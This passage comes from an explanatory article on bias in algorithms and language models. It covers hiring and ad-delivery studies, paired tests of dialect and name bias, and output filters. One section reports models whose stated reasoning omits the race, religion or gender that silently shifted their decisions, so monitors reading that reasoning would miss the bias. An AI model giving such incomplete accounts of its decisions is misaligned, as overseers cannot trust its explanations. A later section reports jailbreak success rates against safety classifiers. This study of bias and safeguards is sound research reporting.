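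This result can occur without a proxy. In New Jersey and New York, employers appear to have replaced the missing information with a guess. French recruiters could have treated minority candidates worse without guessing, because they lost context that had made them more lenient. In both cases the decisions changed, and the direction of the change depended on how people had used the information before it was hidden.

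### A health-care algorithm that predicted cost

Software can also produce a racial gap without receiving anyone's race. In one American health care algorithm, the gap came from what the software was designed to predict. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, examined one of the commercial algorithms that health systems use to choose which patients with complex needs should get extra help. It gave each patient a risk score without using race as an input, and patients with high scores could get additional care.

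The score predicted future health-care costs. Costs tend to rise with need because sick people use more care, but unequal access means that less money is spent on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. Two patients might have the same illnesses, but one sees specialists regularly and costs $10,000 a year, while the other struggles to get appointments and costs $7,000. An algorithm that predicts both costs perfectly will rank the second patient lower. It can do this from last year's bills, without inferring anyone's race.

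Obermeyer and colleagues tested that algorithm by comparing the health of patients who had the same risk score. At a given score, Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients, with more signs of uncontrolled illness, so they had to be sicker to qualify for extra help. An auditor who compared only predicted and actual costs would find nothing wrong. Obermeyer and colleagues estimated that removing the disparity would raise the Black share of patients receiving extra help from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

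Changing what the algorithm predicted worked better than deleting more inputs would have. Public Health Post's *Race and Algorithms* reports that moving away from predicting future cost alone reduced the bias by 84 per cent. This changed the decision policy itself, since the new algorithm ranks patients differently. Many of the fields in medical records that reveal a patient's race also describe the patient's health, so deleting them would have removed useful information and left the algorithm predicting the wrong quantity.

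The comparison required each patient's race and a measure of illness separate from the score, neither of which the algorithm used to rank patients. A health system that had deleted race from all its records in the hope of being fair could not have run this test.

### Facebook's audiences without demographics

Facebook's Lookalike Audiences tool let advertisers upload a list of people, such as existing customers, and assembled a larger audience of users who resembled them. If most of the customers were white, the new audience could be mostly white too, which is a problem for housing or job ads. After a 2019 settlement with the National Fair Housing Alliance, a civil rights organisation, Facebook provided a version for such ads, Special Ad Audiences, that did not use demographic fields to find similar people.

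Sapiezynski and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithms that "Don't See Color"*, tested both tools by uploading lists of people whose race they knew and checking who else ended up in the resulting audience. When they started from a list of 10,000 Black people, the Lookalike Audience contained 61 per cent of a much larger list of Black people and only 16 per cent of an equally large list of white people. The corresponding Special Ad Audience was skewed the same way, though perhaps slightly less, so removing the demographic fields had barely changed whom the tool selected.

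This is close to a pure case of redundant encoding, since the tool was designed to find people who resembled a list, and the remaining data were enough to reproduce the list's racial make-up. However, Sapiezynski and colleagues could check only people on their own lists, most of whom lived in North Carolina, while most of each audience probably lived elsewhere. They say the results suggest a similar skew across the whole audience but are not conclusive.

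The US government sued Facebook's owner, Meta, over housing ads and settled the case in June 2022. Meta denied wrongdoing and paid a penalty of $115,054, the highest the law allowed (Reuters, 2022). According to the Justice Department's case summary, *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc.*, Meta also stopped using Special Ad Audiences for housing ads and agreed to build a new system for controlling who sees them.

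### A target for the audience actually reached

The new system, called the Variance Reduction System, measures who has seen an ad and corrects the difference from a target, rather than trying to keep demographic information out of the process. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (Imana, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes how it works.

The target starts with the eligible audience, which is everyone who fits the advertiser's criteria and has recently seen any ad on Meta's platforms. Call *E* the share of recent ad views in that audience that went to a given group, and *D* the group's share of the views of this particular ad. The settlement's measure, which it calls variance, adds up the differences across groups and halves the total:

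variance = ½ Σ |*E* − *D*|.

If Black users account for 42 per cent of the eligible views and 62 per cent of one ad's views, and everyone else is white, the variance is ½ × (0.20 + 0.20), or 20 per cent. This is the share of the ad's views that would have to move from one group to the other to match the eligible views. Meta had to bring the variance down to 10 per cent or less for estimated race on 81 per cent of housing ads with at least 1,000 views, and for sex on 91.7 per cent.

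Facebook runs an automatic auction each time it could show a user an ad. The winner depends on the advertiser's bid and on Meta's estimate of how likely the user is to respond, so an ad can be shown disproportionately to one group even when the advertiser targeted everyone. When that happens, the new system raises or lowers the bid for particular users. The component that chooses these adjustments receives the latest variance measurement and a list of numbers summarising the user, but not the user's race or sex. It has learned which adjustments tend to reduce the variance.

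So the system uses proxies on purpose. The information that let Special Ad Audiences reproduce a racial skew also lets a bidding program correct one without data on anyone's race. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) notes that if the system achieves its goal, the effect is the same as using the demographic variables directly. Meta as a whole still uses information about race, because it has to estimate users' race from their surnames and postcodes to measure the variance.

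Meta introduced the system in January 2023. It later added to its announcement, *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (2023), that an independent reviewer had confirmed that the system met the agreed standards. Meta pays the reviewer and supplies the totals the reviewer works from. Imana and colleagues ran their own test by buying 36 pairs of identical ads and labelling one of each pair as a housing ad, which switches the system on. The ads were for things such as hair products, golf and university courses, because Meta can reject a housing ad that lacks the label. In all 18 pairs that measured race, the variance was above 10 per cent without the system and below 10 per cent with it. Variance by sex was mostly low even without the system.

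Outsiders can't see Meta's target, so Imana and colleagues estimated it by averaging the audiences of the ads that ran with the system on. This weakens the result, because those ads were bound to come out fairly close to their own average. But the raw audiences also changed. Black users received about 60 to 65 per cent of the hair product ad's views without the system, and 43 to 44 per cent with it.

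Ads reached 9.8 per cent fewer people on average when Meta's system was on, and the cost of reaching each person rose by 12 per cent. In four of six tests with the hair product ad, fewer people in both groups being compared saw it. A narrower gap is of little use to people looking for a flat if fewer of them see the ad. Imana and colleagues split an advertiser's budget between groups instead and reached more people in every group at lower cost than Meta's system did, so the loss was avoidable.

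The measure can also miss uneven delivery. It counts views instead of people, so an ad that 100 men see once each and one woman sees 100 times has a variance of zero. It also gives equal weight to every ad above a minimum size. In a sample of about 33,000 political ads, the largest 19 per cent accounted for 79 per cent of views. If housing ads follow a similar pattern, Meta could meet the 81 per cent requirement for race while leaving most views uncorrected. Imana and colleagues show only that the terms would permit this, not that Meta did it.

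Meta voluntarily extended the system to job and credit ads, where the settlement's targets do not apply, and the correction there was weaker. When Imana and colleagues labelled the hair product ad as a job or credit ad, Black users still received 55 to 60 per cent of the views, much closer to the result without the system.

Even for housing, the settlement was due to end on June 27, 2026, the Justice Department told the court. Unless the parties extended it, Meta has had no duty under the agreement since then to meet the targets or submit to review.

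### Hidden inputs and filtered text

The store managers in New Jersey were filling real vacancies and did not know they were part of an experiment, so their callbacks are better evidence of how employers behave than questionnaire answers would be. But callbacks do not show why managers chose those applicants. Agan and Starr consider another explanation for their results, in which some employers refuse to hire Black applicants out of prejudice and also refuse anyone with a record. Removing the box would then open those employers to white applicants with records and change nothing for Black applicants. Real employers could well include both this kind and others who guess from race whether an applicant has a record. The apparent losses among Black men without records suggest that guessing played a part, but the study was too small to test these subgroup differences.

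These studies also provide little evidence about filtering text. Legislators, officials and companies hid a fact from a decision-maker, replaced the quantity that an algorithm predicted, or adjusted who saw an ad. Nobody edited an explanation after the decision or penalised a recruiter for writing down a suspect reason. The managers did not have to give reasons. A researcher testing whether suppressing the words alters the choice would have to give the same decision-maker the same application repeatedly, with and without the suppression. A store manager would soon notice the repetition, but a language model can be run on the same application thousands of times with no memory of earlier runs.

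## Paired tests of language models: what they say about groups and what they decide

A language model can describe Black people in flattering terms and still judge someone more harshly for writing in African American English. Researchers look for this mismatch with paired tests, in which two prompts differ only in the feature that signals a person's group. Some of these tests measure the probability that the model's next word is "lazy" or "reliable". In others, the model makes a decision, such as whether to interview a candidate. The two kinds of test have often shown biases in opposite directions.

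### Matched guise probing

Sociolinguists study attitudes to dialect by playing listeners recordings in two languages or dialects and asking what the speakers are like. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, adapted this "matched guise" technique for language models. They began with 2,019 tweets in African American English, each with a translation into standard American English. One tweet begins "I be so happy when I wake up", and its translation has "am" in place of "be". They put each text into an unfinished sentence of the form "a person who says [text] tends to be".

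A language model assigns a probability to every word that could come next. The researchers could therefore measure how likely each model was to continue with "lazy", "intelligent" or some other adjective, without asking for an opinion and without mentioning race. Their score for an adjective *x* is the average, over all the pairs, of

log [ *P*(*x* | African American English text) ÷ *P*(*x* | standard English text) ].

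If a model gives "lazy" a probability of 0.3 per cent after the tweet and 0.2 per cent after the translation, the ratio is 1.5 and its natural logarithm is about 0.41. A score of zero means dialect makes no difference, and a positive score means the model associates the word more with African American English. Small changes to the unfinished sentence can shift these probabilities unpredictably, so Hofmann and colleagues used several wordings. Because speakers of different dialects often write about different things, the researchers also ran the test on 2,000 unrelated tweets from each dialect and got similar results.

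They tested 12 models from the GPT-2, RoBERTa, T5, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 families. The adjectives came from a series of studies, starting in 1933, that asked Americans which words best described various ethnic groups. "Ignorant", "lazy" and "stupid" were among the five words that people in the 1933 study chose most often for African Americans, and among the five that GPT-2, RoBERTa and T5 associated most strongly with African American English.

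The associations were much more positive when the prompt named race ("Black" or "White") instead of including a tweet. The top words from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were all favourable for Black people ("brilliant", for example) but all unfavourable for speakers of the dialect. Further tests with Appalachian English and garbled text showed that a general penalty for non-standard writing could not explain the result.

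### Jobs and verdicts

Hofmann and colleagues then replaced the adjectives with occupations. Most of the jobs that the models associated least with African American English, such as professor and economist, require a degree. Cook, soldier and guard were among the jobs they associated with it most. Occupations with a stronger association tended to have lower prestige in a US survey, though the strength of the association explained only about a fifth of the variation in prestige.

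They also set up imaginary trials. The prompt described a person accused of an unspecified crime, and the only evidence was one of the tweets, presented as the defendant's statement. The models convicted in 68.7 per cent of trials when the statement was in African American English and in 62.1 per cent when it was in standard English. In another version, the defendant had committed first-degree murder and the model had to choose between a life sentence and a death sentence. It chose death 27.7 per cent of the time when the statement was in African American English and 22.8 per cent when it was in standard English. The conviction gap appeared in every model family that could be tested this way, and the death-sentence gap in every family except T5.

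Hofmann and colleagues inferred these verdicts from word probabilities instead of having the models write them. They compared the probabilities of "convicted" and "acquitted", adjusted each for how likely the word was with no statement in the prompt, and counted the higher result as the decision. Suppose a model gives "convicted" a probability of 90 per cent without a statement and 88 per cent after a particular tweet. This method records an acquittal because the tweet made conviction less likely, but a model that had to write a verdict would nearly always convict. The adjustment helps to detect small effects of dialect, but it also means that 68.7 per cent is not the conviction rate that users would see.

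The tweets had nothing to do with crime, and the researchers left out all other evidence to isolate the effect of dialect. A real case file would also contain evidence such as witness statements and forensic reports, so dialect could have much less influence. The models are also old, since the newest was a June 2023 version of GPT-4. The experiment is good evidence that those models associated the dialect with guilt, but much weaker evidence about how a current model would decide a realistic case.

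### What human feedback changed

Unlike its predecessor GPT-3, GPT-3.5 was trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback. This training could have changed the hidden associations as well as the open ones. Hofmann and colleagues compared the two models by averaging the favourability of each model's top five adjectives on a scale from −2 to 2.

When the prompt named Black people, the average rose from 0.22 in GPT-3 to 1.05 in GPT-3.5. When only dialect hinted at race, it went from −1.15 to −1.03, a difference that chance could easily produce (p = 0.6). However, the comparison used only nine prompt wordings and one pair of models, so it could have missed a modest change in either direction. Larger models also showed less open prejudice than smaller ones but more prejudice about dialect, even though they were better at predicting text in African American English.

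Hofmann and colleagues point out that common feedback datasets contain no examples that would train a model to treat the two dialects equally. A rater can easily mark down an insulting sentence about Black people, but can detect a difference in treatment only by comparing the model's answers to both versions of a text, which raters don't normally see together.

In *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025) looked for a similar split in eight models trained with human feedback, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. GPT-4 did very well on standard bias tests. One such test describes two people and asks which of them was at fault, without giving enough information to tell. GPT-4 correctly chose "not enough info" 98 per cent of the time.

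Bai and colleagues then gave the models lists of words and asked them to write one of two group labels after each word. For a list of school subjects and the labels "girl" and "boy", the score is

(share of "girl" words that are humanities) + (share of "boy" words that are sciences) − 1.

A score of 0 means no association, and 1 is the maximum. In one run, GPT-4 labeled seven subjects "girl" and seven "boy". Five of the "girl" subjects were humanities and five of the "boy" subjects were sciences, for a score of about 0.43. In another run, it wrote "white" after all eight pleasant words and "black" after all eight unpleasant ones, for a score of 1. Across the eight models, the test found stereotyped associations for 19 of 21 stereotypes.

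### Comparing two people

Labelling words differs from making decisions about people, so Bai and colleagues built a decision task to match each word list. In one task, the model writes profiles of a young married couple, Julia and Ben, and then suggests which of them should lead a workshop on weddings and which should lead one on management. GPT-4 tended to give Julia the wedding workshop. It also tended to recommend candidates with Black, Hispanic, Asian or Arabic names for lower-status jobs and candidates with typically white names for higher-status ones.

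GPT-4 showed less bias when it considered one person at a time. It answered yes 91 per cent of the time when asked whether a female student should study science, and 100 per cent of the time when asked about the humanities. A model that considers people separately can recommend science to everyone. If it has to divide two roles between two people, one of them must get the less desirable role, and even a slight association may determine which person gets it.

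The word lists also predicted the decisions. In GPT-4, a one-point rise in the association score, the distance from no association to the maximum, multiplied the odds of a stereotyped decision by about 2.7. But GPT-4 did both tasks in one prompt, so its word list was in its input when it made the decision and may have influenced the result. Bai and colleagues also acknowledge that their decision tasks mirror the word lists, which may make the tasks less like real decisions. When they had GPT-4 check its own responses for bias, it mostly failed to find any, so an output filter built on the same model would probably have let those responses through.

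Comparison also affects dialect bias. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) had LLaMA-3.1-8B, DeepSeek-V3 and a small version of GPT-4 score the same 2,019 pairs of tweets from 1 to 5 on 12 traits, such as intelligence and rudeness. The models generally rated standard English more favourably even when they scored one tweet at a time. Most of the gaps grew when both versions of a tweet appeared in the same prompt. For DeepSeek-V3, the average effect size (the mean gap divided by how much the gap varies between pairs) rose by 52 per cent.

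When tweets were scored one at a time, the largest gaps were in articulation, incoherence and unsophistication, which describe the writing at least as much as the writer. The prompts were also about the tweet rather than its author. These scores are therefore weaker evidence of prejudice against speakers than low scores for honesty or effort would be. But recruiters compare candidates with each other, so auditing one text at a time could underestimate the effect of dialect in hiring.

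Kondapally and colleagues also tried to remove the gap by fine-tuning LLaMA to give each tweet in African American English the score it had given the standard version when scoring that version alone. When the model scored tweets singly, as in training, the gap shrank for half of the twelve traits. The improvement did not carry over reliably to side-by-side comparisons, where the gap grew for eight traits.

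### Naming the group

Safety training that teaches a model to avoid open racism might make it more careful when it is told which group a person belongs to. Kondapally and colleagues tested this by labelling each tweet with its dialect. The labels widened the gaps between dialects for DeepSeek-V3 and the GPT-4 model in side-by-side comparisons, but narrowed them for DeepSeek-V3 and LLaMA when tweets were presented one at a time.

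This increase and an earlier result from Hofmann and colleagues, who got more favourable words when they named the group, could both be correct, although Kondapally and colleagues describe them as contrary. Hofmann and colleagues named a race and supplied no tweet, so the model could draw only on its general associations with the words "Black" and "White", whereas Kondapally and colleagues named a dialect and supplied the text to be judged. Training a model to write politely about Black people need not teach it to rate their dialect fairly.

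How a user's identity is conveyed can also affect the service they get. In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) gave two open models 2,219 sentence openings to complete. In some prompts, the user claimed to be a Black, white or Singaporean man. In others, the user gave no self-description but wrote the instruction in African American English, Singaporean English or standard English. One model, Gemma-3-12B, failed to complete the sentence 7.5 percentage points more often for users who said they were Black than for those who said they were white. The corresponding difference was 0.6 points when dialect was the only signal.

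Haq and Saldías argue that safety training reacts to explicit statements of identity and misses dialect, but their more detailed counts make this less certain. Only 38 of Gemma's 1,743 failures were outright refusals. In the rest, the model did things such as ask for the full prompt, possibly because a sentence fragment had confused it. These softer failures numbered 630 for users who said they were Black, 848 in total for users who said they were white or Singaporean, 116 for African American English and 95 for standard English without a self-description. Any self-description seems to have caused trouble, and a Black one the most. Avoiding a self-description explains most of the apparent benefit of writing in dialect.

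### When probabilities and choices disagree

A model's probabilities can shift without changing its decisions. Suppose dialect lowers the probability of the answer "approve" from 90 to 80 per cent. A system that always takes the most likely answer will still approve the applicant. One that draws answers at random according to their probabilities will approve 10 fewer in every 100. If the probability instead falls from 52 to 48 per cent, the system that takes the most likely answer will switch from approving all such applicants to approving none. The margins recorded in the mortgage study mentioned earlier help show how close a model is to such a switch.

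Adjective probabilities are further removed from decisions, because a system that approves tenants may never use the words "lazy" or "reliable". In *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, Abdullah and Orji (2026) studied such adjectives in ten models that anyone can download. They took 260 pairs from the same collection of tweets and added versions in Nigerian Standard English and Nigerian Pidgin. They prompted the models to judge the speaker as a possible tenant, neighbour or roommate.

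Across the three roles, African American English made negative adjectives about 17 per cent more likely on average than standard American English did. This increase is proportional, so a probability of 0.2 per cent would rise to about 0.23 per cent. The direction was fairly consistent, with all ten models showing an increase in the roommate role, but the effect was small by the usual statistical standards. Abdullah and Orji also replaced dialect with a trivial difference, such as whether the speaker likes red or blue, and found that dialect moved the probabilities only modestly further.

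In some pairs of opposites, both words became more likely. In the roommate role, African American English raised the probability of "dirty" by 32 per cent and of "clean" by about 22 per cent. The odds of "dirty" against "clean" therefore rose by only about 8 per cent, and a model choosing a roommate might make almost the same choices as before.

The models also associated Nigerian Pidgin with more negative adjectives than standard American English, but they associated Nigerian Standard English with fewer, so bias against Nigerians does not fully explain the results. Nigerian Standard English was the easiest of the four varieties for the models to predict, and African American English was the hardest. Part of the negative association may therefore come from unfamiliarity with a dialect, though four varieties are too few to establish this. Abdullah and Orji state that they measured probabilities,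 not decisions.

*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) compares models' probabilities with their choices, although the choice is how to continue a text, not how to treat a person. After a passage in African American English, all six models gave a higher probability to a continuation in standard English than to one in African American English. The researchers then made the models pick one of the two in a multiple-choice question. Phi-4 picked standard English 59.9 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 split its choices about evenly, but Gemma-3, contrary to its probabilities, picked African American English 63.4 per cent of the time.

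### Decisions about whole applications

Tests that ask for a decision have mostly found small advantages for women and minority applicants. Tamkin, Askell and colleagues at Anthropic (2023) ran an early one on the company's own model, Claude 2.0. For *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions*, they used a language model to write 70 yes-or-no questions on matters such as loans, visas and parole, in which "yes" was always good for the person. They varied the person's age, race and gender and recorded the probability of "yes".

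Claude 2.0 was more likely to decide in favour of women, non-binary people and people who were not white than in favour of a 60-year-old white man, and less likely to decide in favour of people older than 60. The racial differences were smaller when the prompt gave a name instead of stating race, and the difference for Black people was no longer statistically significant. Tamkin and colleagues removed most of the differences by adding instructions to the prompt, such as a statement that discrimination is illegal.

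Such instructions can fail when the prompt is more realistic. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) found little bias when they gave newer models, including GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet, a simple hiring task and a warning against discrimination. They then kept the warning and added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, a description of its culture from its careers page, or an instruction to accept only the top 10 per cent of candidates. With these details, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points, and every gap favoured Black over white candidates or women over men.

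Removing names from CVs did not eliminate the bias. Karvonen and Marks added a line to anonymous CVs saying that the candidate belonged to a college alumni network. The models' decisions differed depending on whether the college was historically Black, such as Howard or Morehouse, or mostly white, such as Georgetown or Emory. The gap shrank when they neutralised the part of the models' activations that corresponded to race, which suggests that the models were using the college as a proxy for race, although a college can also signal prestige or region.

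Arcuschin and colleagues found effects in the same direction with their automated paired test on seven models acting as recruiters, loan officers and admissions officers. Their totals cover six of the models and include only effects seldom mentioned in the models' reasoning. All 22 effects of gender favoured women, and all 21 effects of race, ethnicity or religion favoured the minority group. Most effects in hiring were between 3 and 5 percentage points. Arcuschin and colleagues think these figures may be too low because their statistical thresholds exclude borderline cases.

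These results seem to conflict with the dialect studies, but the tests differ in several ways at once.

| Study | How the test signals the group | What it measures | Direction of bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hofmann and colleagues | Dialect of a tweet | Word probabilities | Against speakers of African American English |
| Abdullah and Orji | Dialect of a tweet | Word probabilities | Against speakers of African American English, slightly |
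| Kondapally and colleagues | Dialect of a tweet | Trait scores, singly and side by side | Against African American English |
| Bai and colleagues | Names and group labels | Choices between two people | Mostly against marginalised groups |
| Tamkin and colleagues | Stated race and gender, or names | Probability of "yes" | For women and non-white people |
| Karvonen and Marks | Names, pronouns and colleges | Interview decisions on a CV | For women and Black candidates |
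| Arcuschin and colleagues | Names and other details | Decisions on a full application | For women and minority applicants |

The difference between dialect and names can't be the whole explanation, because Bai and colleagues used names and still found that GPT-4 steered Black candidates towards lower-status jobs. Side-by-side comparison can't fully explain the results either, because Hofmann and colleagues presented one text at a time. The amount of information probably matters too. A CV contains a lot of information about whether somebody can do a job, while a tweet about a bad dream contains almost none, so the model has little besides the dialect to base its decision on. None of these studies varies the signal, the task and the amount of information separately on the same models, so they can't show how much each contributes.

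One model may have biases in both directions. In the loan test by Arcuschin and colleagues, Gemma 3 12B approved applications with a formal tone 3.3 percentage points more often than informal ones, and applicants who seemed proficient in English 3.5 points more often than those who did not. In the hiring test, the same model favoured candidates with African American names by 3.3 points. An applicant with a typically Black name who writes in African American English might gain from the name and lose from the writing, although informal writing is not the same as a dialect. A test that changes only names would not detect the loss.

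The reason for the preference for women and minorities is also unclear. Developers may have overcorrected when they trained models against prejudice, but a paired test shows only that a feature changed the decision, not how the model came to respond to that feature. The direction of the preference may differ in later models, since the newest models in these decision tests date from 2025.

### Reasons that leave out the deciding factor

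The models in the hiring tests often explained their decisions before giving them. Karvonen and Marks found that the models gave neutral reasons even when race or gender had changed the interview rates. A monitor that checked this reasoning for racial or sexist language would have had nothing to flag.

Arcuschin and colleagues found, for example, that Claude Sonnet 4 approved loans 3.7 percentage points more often when the applicant belonged to a minority religion. Its reasoning cited religion in only 12.4 per cent of the pairs in which the decision flipped. A 3.7-point effect leaves most decisions the same, so an explanation that doesn't mention religion is usually accurate. The omission is misleading in the small share of cases where religion changed the decision, and a reader can't identify those cases from a single explanation.

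To check the method, they instructed a model to favour or disfavour certain features, either secretly or openly. Their software detected 34 of the 40 secret biases and correctly excluded all 40 open ones. The method has weaknesses on real models, though. The program that judges whether an explanation cites a feature agreed with human annotators 84 per cent of the time, and it can miss explanations that cite a proxy rather than the feature. For about a third of the reported biases, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the effect size includes zero, so some of them may not be real. The effects' consistent direction across tasks and models is stronger evidence than any single figure.

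An auditor can learn something, but not much, about bias in a model's answers from bias in its reasoning. Rajwal, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Do Biased Models Have Biased Thoughts?*, measured 11 kinds of bias in the reasoning and answers of five models and found correlations below 0.6 between the two. Even at 0.6, bias in the reasoning would account for only 36 per cent of the variation in the bias of the answers.

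Models also differ in how much they write about race. Arcuschin and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 mentioned one race-related feature in 6 per cent of its responses, while Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned it in 67.5 per cent. Grok wrote, for instance, that a candidate called Shanice was probably from an underrepresented minority. In admissions it sometimes counted diversity in an applicant's favour, but when it mentioned demographic details in lending, it called them irrelevant. Of 30 features that silently shifted the other models' decisions, Grok openly mentioned 10, and another 17 had no significant effect on its decisions.

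An employer that blocked every explanation mentioning race would block many of Grok's and very few of GPT-4.1's. Yet GPT-4.1 also favoured candidates with typically Black names, by about 3 percentage points, and the employer would need a paired test to detect this preference.

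## Tests of filters placed on a finished model

The crudest kind of output filter searches for banned words. If "race" is banned, the filter blocks a sentence that holds a candidate's race against her, but also one that says race played no part. Most commercial filters instead use a classifier trained on examples of acceptable and unacceptable text. Researchers test these filters by running many texts or conversations through them, then counting the unacceptable ones they miss and the acceptable ones they block.

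### Scores and thresholds

The classifier gives each text a score, often between 0 and 1, and the operator chooses the threshold at which the system acts. *Not Safe for All* (Kim, Choi and Kim, 2026) tested a classifier that screens requests to image generators and has a threshold of 0.5. This classifier gave a score of 0.07 to a request for a black and white photograph of an unmade bed with a laptop on it, so the request passed.

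Many systems show a refusal when a filter flags text. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes a system that switches models instead. If a classifier detects that someone has asked Claude Fable 5 for help with a restricted biology task, or that the answer is harmful, the system sends the request to Claude Opus 5, which is less capable in biology.

Other systems rewrite the text. The one in *Decoding-Time Debiasing via Process Reward Models* (Ur Raheem, 2026) does this word by word, without changing the model's parameters. The model proposes a word, then flags it if it could reinforce a stereotype. When a word is flagged, the system looks for a better one, for example by having a separate judge model criticise the first. GPT-4o-mini flagged 13 per cent of its words, and the much smaller Gemma 3 flagged 95 per cent. Most words in any text are neutral, so Gemma's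 figure probably reflects misclassification more than biased writing.

Lowering the threshold catches more harmful text but also blocks more harmless text. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a deliberate "safety margin" in which the classifiers block requests that are probably harmless in order to miss fewer harmful ones. When Fable 5 launched in June 2026, the company blocked almost all biology questions. Across all topics, the safeguards triggered in less than 5 per cent of sessions on average.

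A better classifier can ease this trade-off. In August, Anthropic retrained the biology classifier on more detailed rules about what is benign. In the company's tests, about 85 per cent fewer biology requests went to the weaker model, and the classifier still generally caught harmful ones. But an earlier update that closed a gap in the cybersecurity classifier also made it flag more routine coding requests.

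### Where the text is the harm

The case for filters is strongest when the text itself is harmful, as with the nerve agent recipe mentioned earlier or a slur that hurts its readers. Blocking the text prevents the harm, regardless of what the model would write without the filter.

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports how well two versions of such a filter work. Both versions mainly target help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic trained the classifiers on artificial examples generated from written rules. The rules allow help with college chemistry homework, for instance, but not with making the most dangerous chemicals. The first version cut the success rate of a set of attempts to get around the model's safety training from 86 per cent to 4.4 per cent, so it stopped about 95 per cent of the attempts that would otherwise have worked.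 It also raised the refusal rate on harmless queries by 0.38 percentage points and the computation needed by 23.7 per cent.

The second version screens every exchange with a probe on the model's activations, which takes little computation. Suspicious exchanges go to a more powerful classifier that reads the question and answer together, since an answer can look harmless on its own. In a month of real use, the system refused 0.05 per cent of harmless queries, and Anthropic estimates that it adds about 1 per cent to computing costs. Testers made 198,000 attempts to defeat it over more than 1,700 hours and found one high-risk vulnerability.

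This is strong evidence that a filter can block dangerous text without inconveniencing many people, although Anthropic was testing its own product. A determined attacker could have a better chance than one success in 198,000 attempts suggests, because an attacker can keep trying and learn from failures. The average refusal rate also doesn't show which users are most affected. Anthropic still sends questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design to the weaker model, and says that Fable 5 is therefore not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. That restriction may be reasonable for keeping a weapon out of someone's hands, but it would be far too severe for preventing a rude reply.

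### Mild wording in long conversations

Stereotypes are harder to filter because a reply can endorse one politely. In *DyMT-ESB*, Hida, Kaneko and colleagues (2026) tested this on six models, using conversations in which GPT-4o-mini played the user. They gave GPT-4o-mini one of 240 stereotypes, such as "women are emotional", and told it to ask about the subject without using slurs or stating the stereotype outright. Each new question took into account the tested model's last answer.

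GPT-4o-mini also judged the replies. A reply counted as biased if it stated, justified or normalised a stereotype, but not if it mentioned one to reject it. Between 9 and 26 per cent of conversations contained a biased reply within five turns, depending on the model and the style of questioning. When the researchers extended the conversations to ten turns, a further 8 to 11 per cent had their first biased reply between turns six and ten.

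Hida and colleagues then ran the finished conversations through ShieldGemma, a guardrail model trained to flag harmful text. They counted a turn as blocked if either the question or the reply scored at least 0.5, and they counted all later turns as blocked too. Even under this strict rule, some of the unblocked replies were biased.

The filter blocked many more conversations from an older test, FairMT-Bench, which uses scripted questions. In two of its categories, the scripted user states stereotypes as facts or argues when the model refuses, and the questions had average ShieldGemma scores of 0.54 and 0.65. The questions that GPT-4o-mini wrote averaged about 0.13 or 0.15, depending on the style. A test full of hostile questions can therefore make a guardrail look more effective against bias than it would be in a polite conversation.

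How serious the misses are depends on what counts as bias. In one reply that both the judge and the human annotators labelled biased, the model agreed that it is valid to feel children are more trouble than they're worth, and many people would not object to that. The judge matched the majority of three annotators, who also wrote the study, on 79 per cent of a sample of replies. ShieldGemma's rules differ from the study's definition of bias, so some of the misses may come from that difference. The researchers used a single threshold, so the test doesn't show how many harmless replies a stricter filter would have blocked.

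Guardrails also disagree with each other. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026) compared three of them on a scale where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard scored 0.60 with each other, but Llama-Guard scored only 0.34 and 0.30 with them, partly because its categories come from Meta's usage policy, which gives a lot of weight to privacy and intellectual property. If a company reports fewer flagged replies after changing its guardrail, the drop may only reflect a different definition of what should be flagged.

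### Résumé summaries without names

A recruiter may rely on a model's summary of a résumé to choose whom to interview. Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026), in *Bias in the Tails*, tested whether such summaries change with the applicant's name. They built 1,073 artificial résumés from standard American job descriptions and matched them to real job postings. Each résumé appeared under eight names, which signalled a man or a woman who was white, Black, Hispanic or Asian.

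Four models wrote nearly a million summaries, each with three sentences about the applicant's experience and a fourth about how well it suited the job. The instructions told the models to leave out sensitive attributes and refer to every applicant as "they", and they nearly always did. The first name was absent from 99.6 per cent of the summaries, and none contained a surname or a gendered pronoun. The researchers removed the summaries that included a name or had the wrong format, then kept only complete sets of eight. The remaining 928,568 summaries contained no names.

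The factual sentences still hardly varied with the name, and neither did the average length or tone of the summaries. The fourth sentence varied more. In the three open models, changing the name caused large shifts in its wording more often than running the same name twice did. In GPT-4o-mini, there was little difference between changing the name and repeating it.

Much of the variation was in agency, the researchers' term for how far a sentence presents the applicant as someone who takes charge. Llama credited an applicant for a chief executive's job with "the ability to direct staff" under an Asian woman's name, and with "staff management" under a Black man's name. A classifier scored the first sentence at 0.08 for agency and the second at 0.90. The researchers chose this pair for its large gap in scores, but many readers would barely notice the difference in wording, so the classifier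 may exaggerate the difference in agency.

The wording did, however, affect scores in a simulated hiring process. Two models rated each applicant's fit for the job from 1 to 10, based on the original résumé, only the fourth sentence of Gemma's summary, or the whole summary. The table compares how much the scores varied between the eight names.

| What the judge read | Judge | Sets of eight whose scores spanned 2 points or more | Pairs of names on opposite sides of a pass mark of 6 |
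|---|---|---|---|
| Original résumé | GPT-4o-mini | 5.4% | 5.6% |
| Original résumé | Gemma | 8.1% | 2.9% |
| Fourth sentence only | GPT-4o-mini | 14.0% | 8.8% |
| Fourth sentence only | Gemma | 20.6% | 10.2% |
| Whole summary | GPT-4o-mini | 5.9% | 4.4% |
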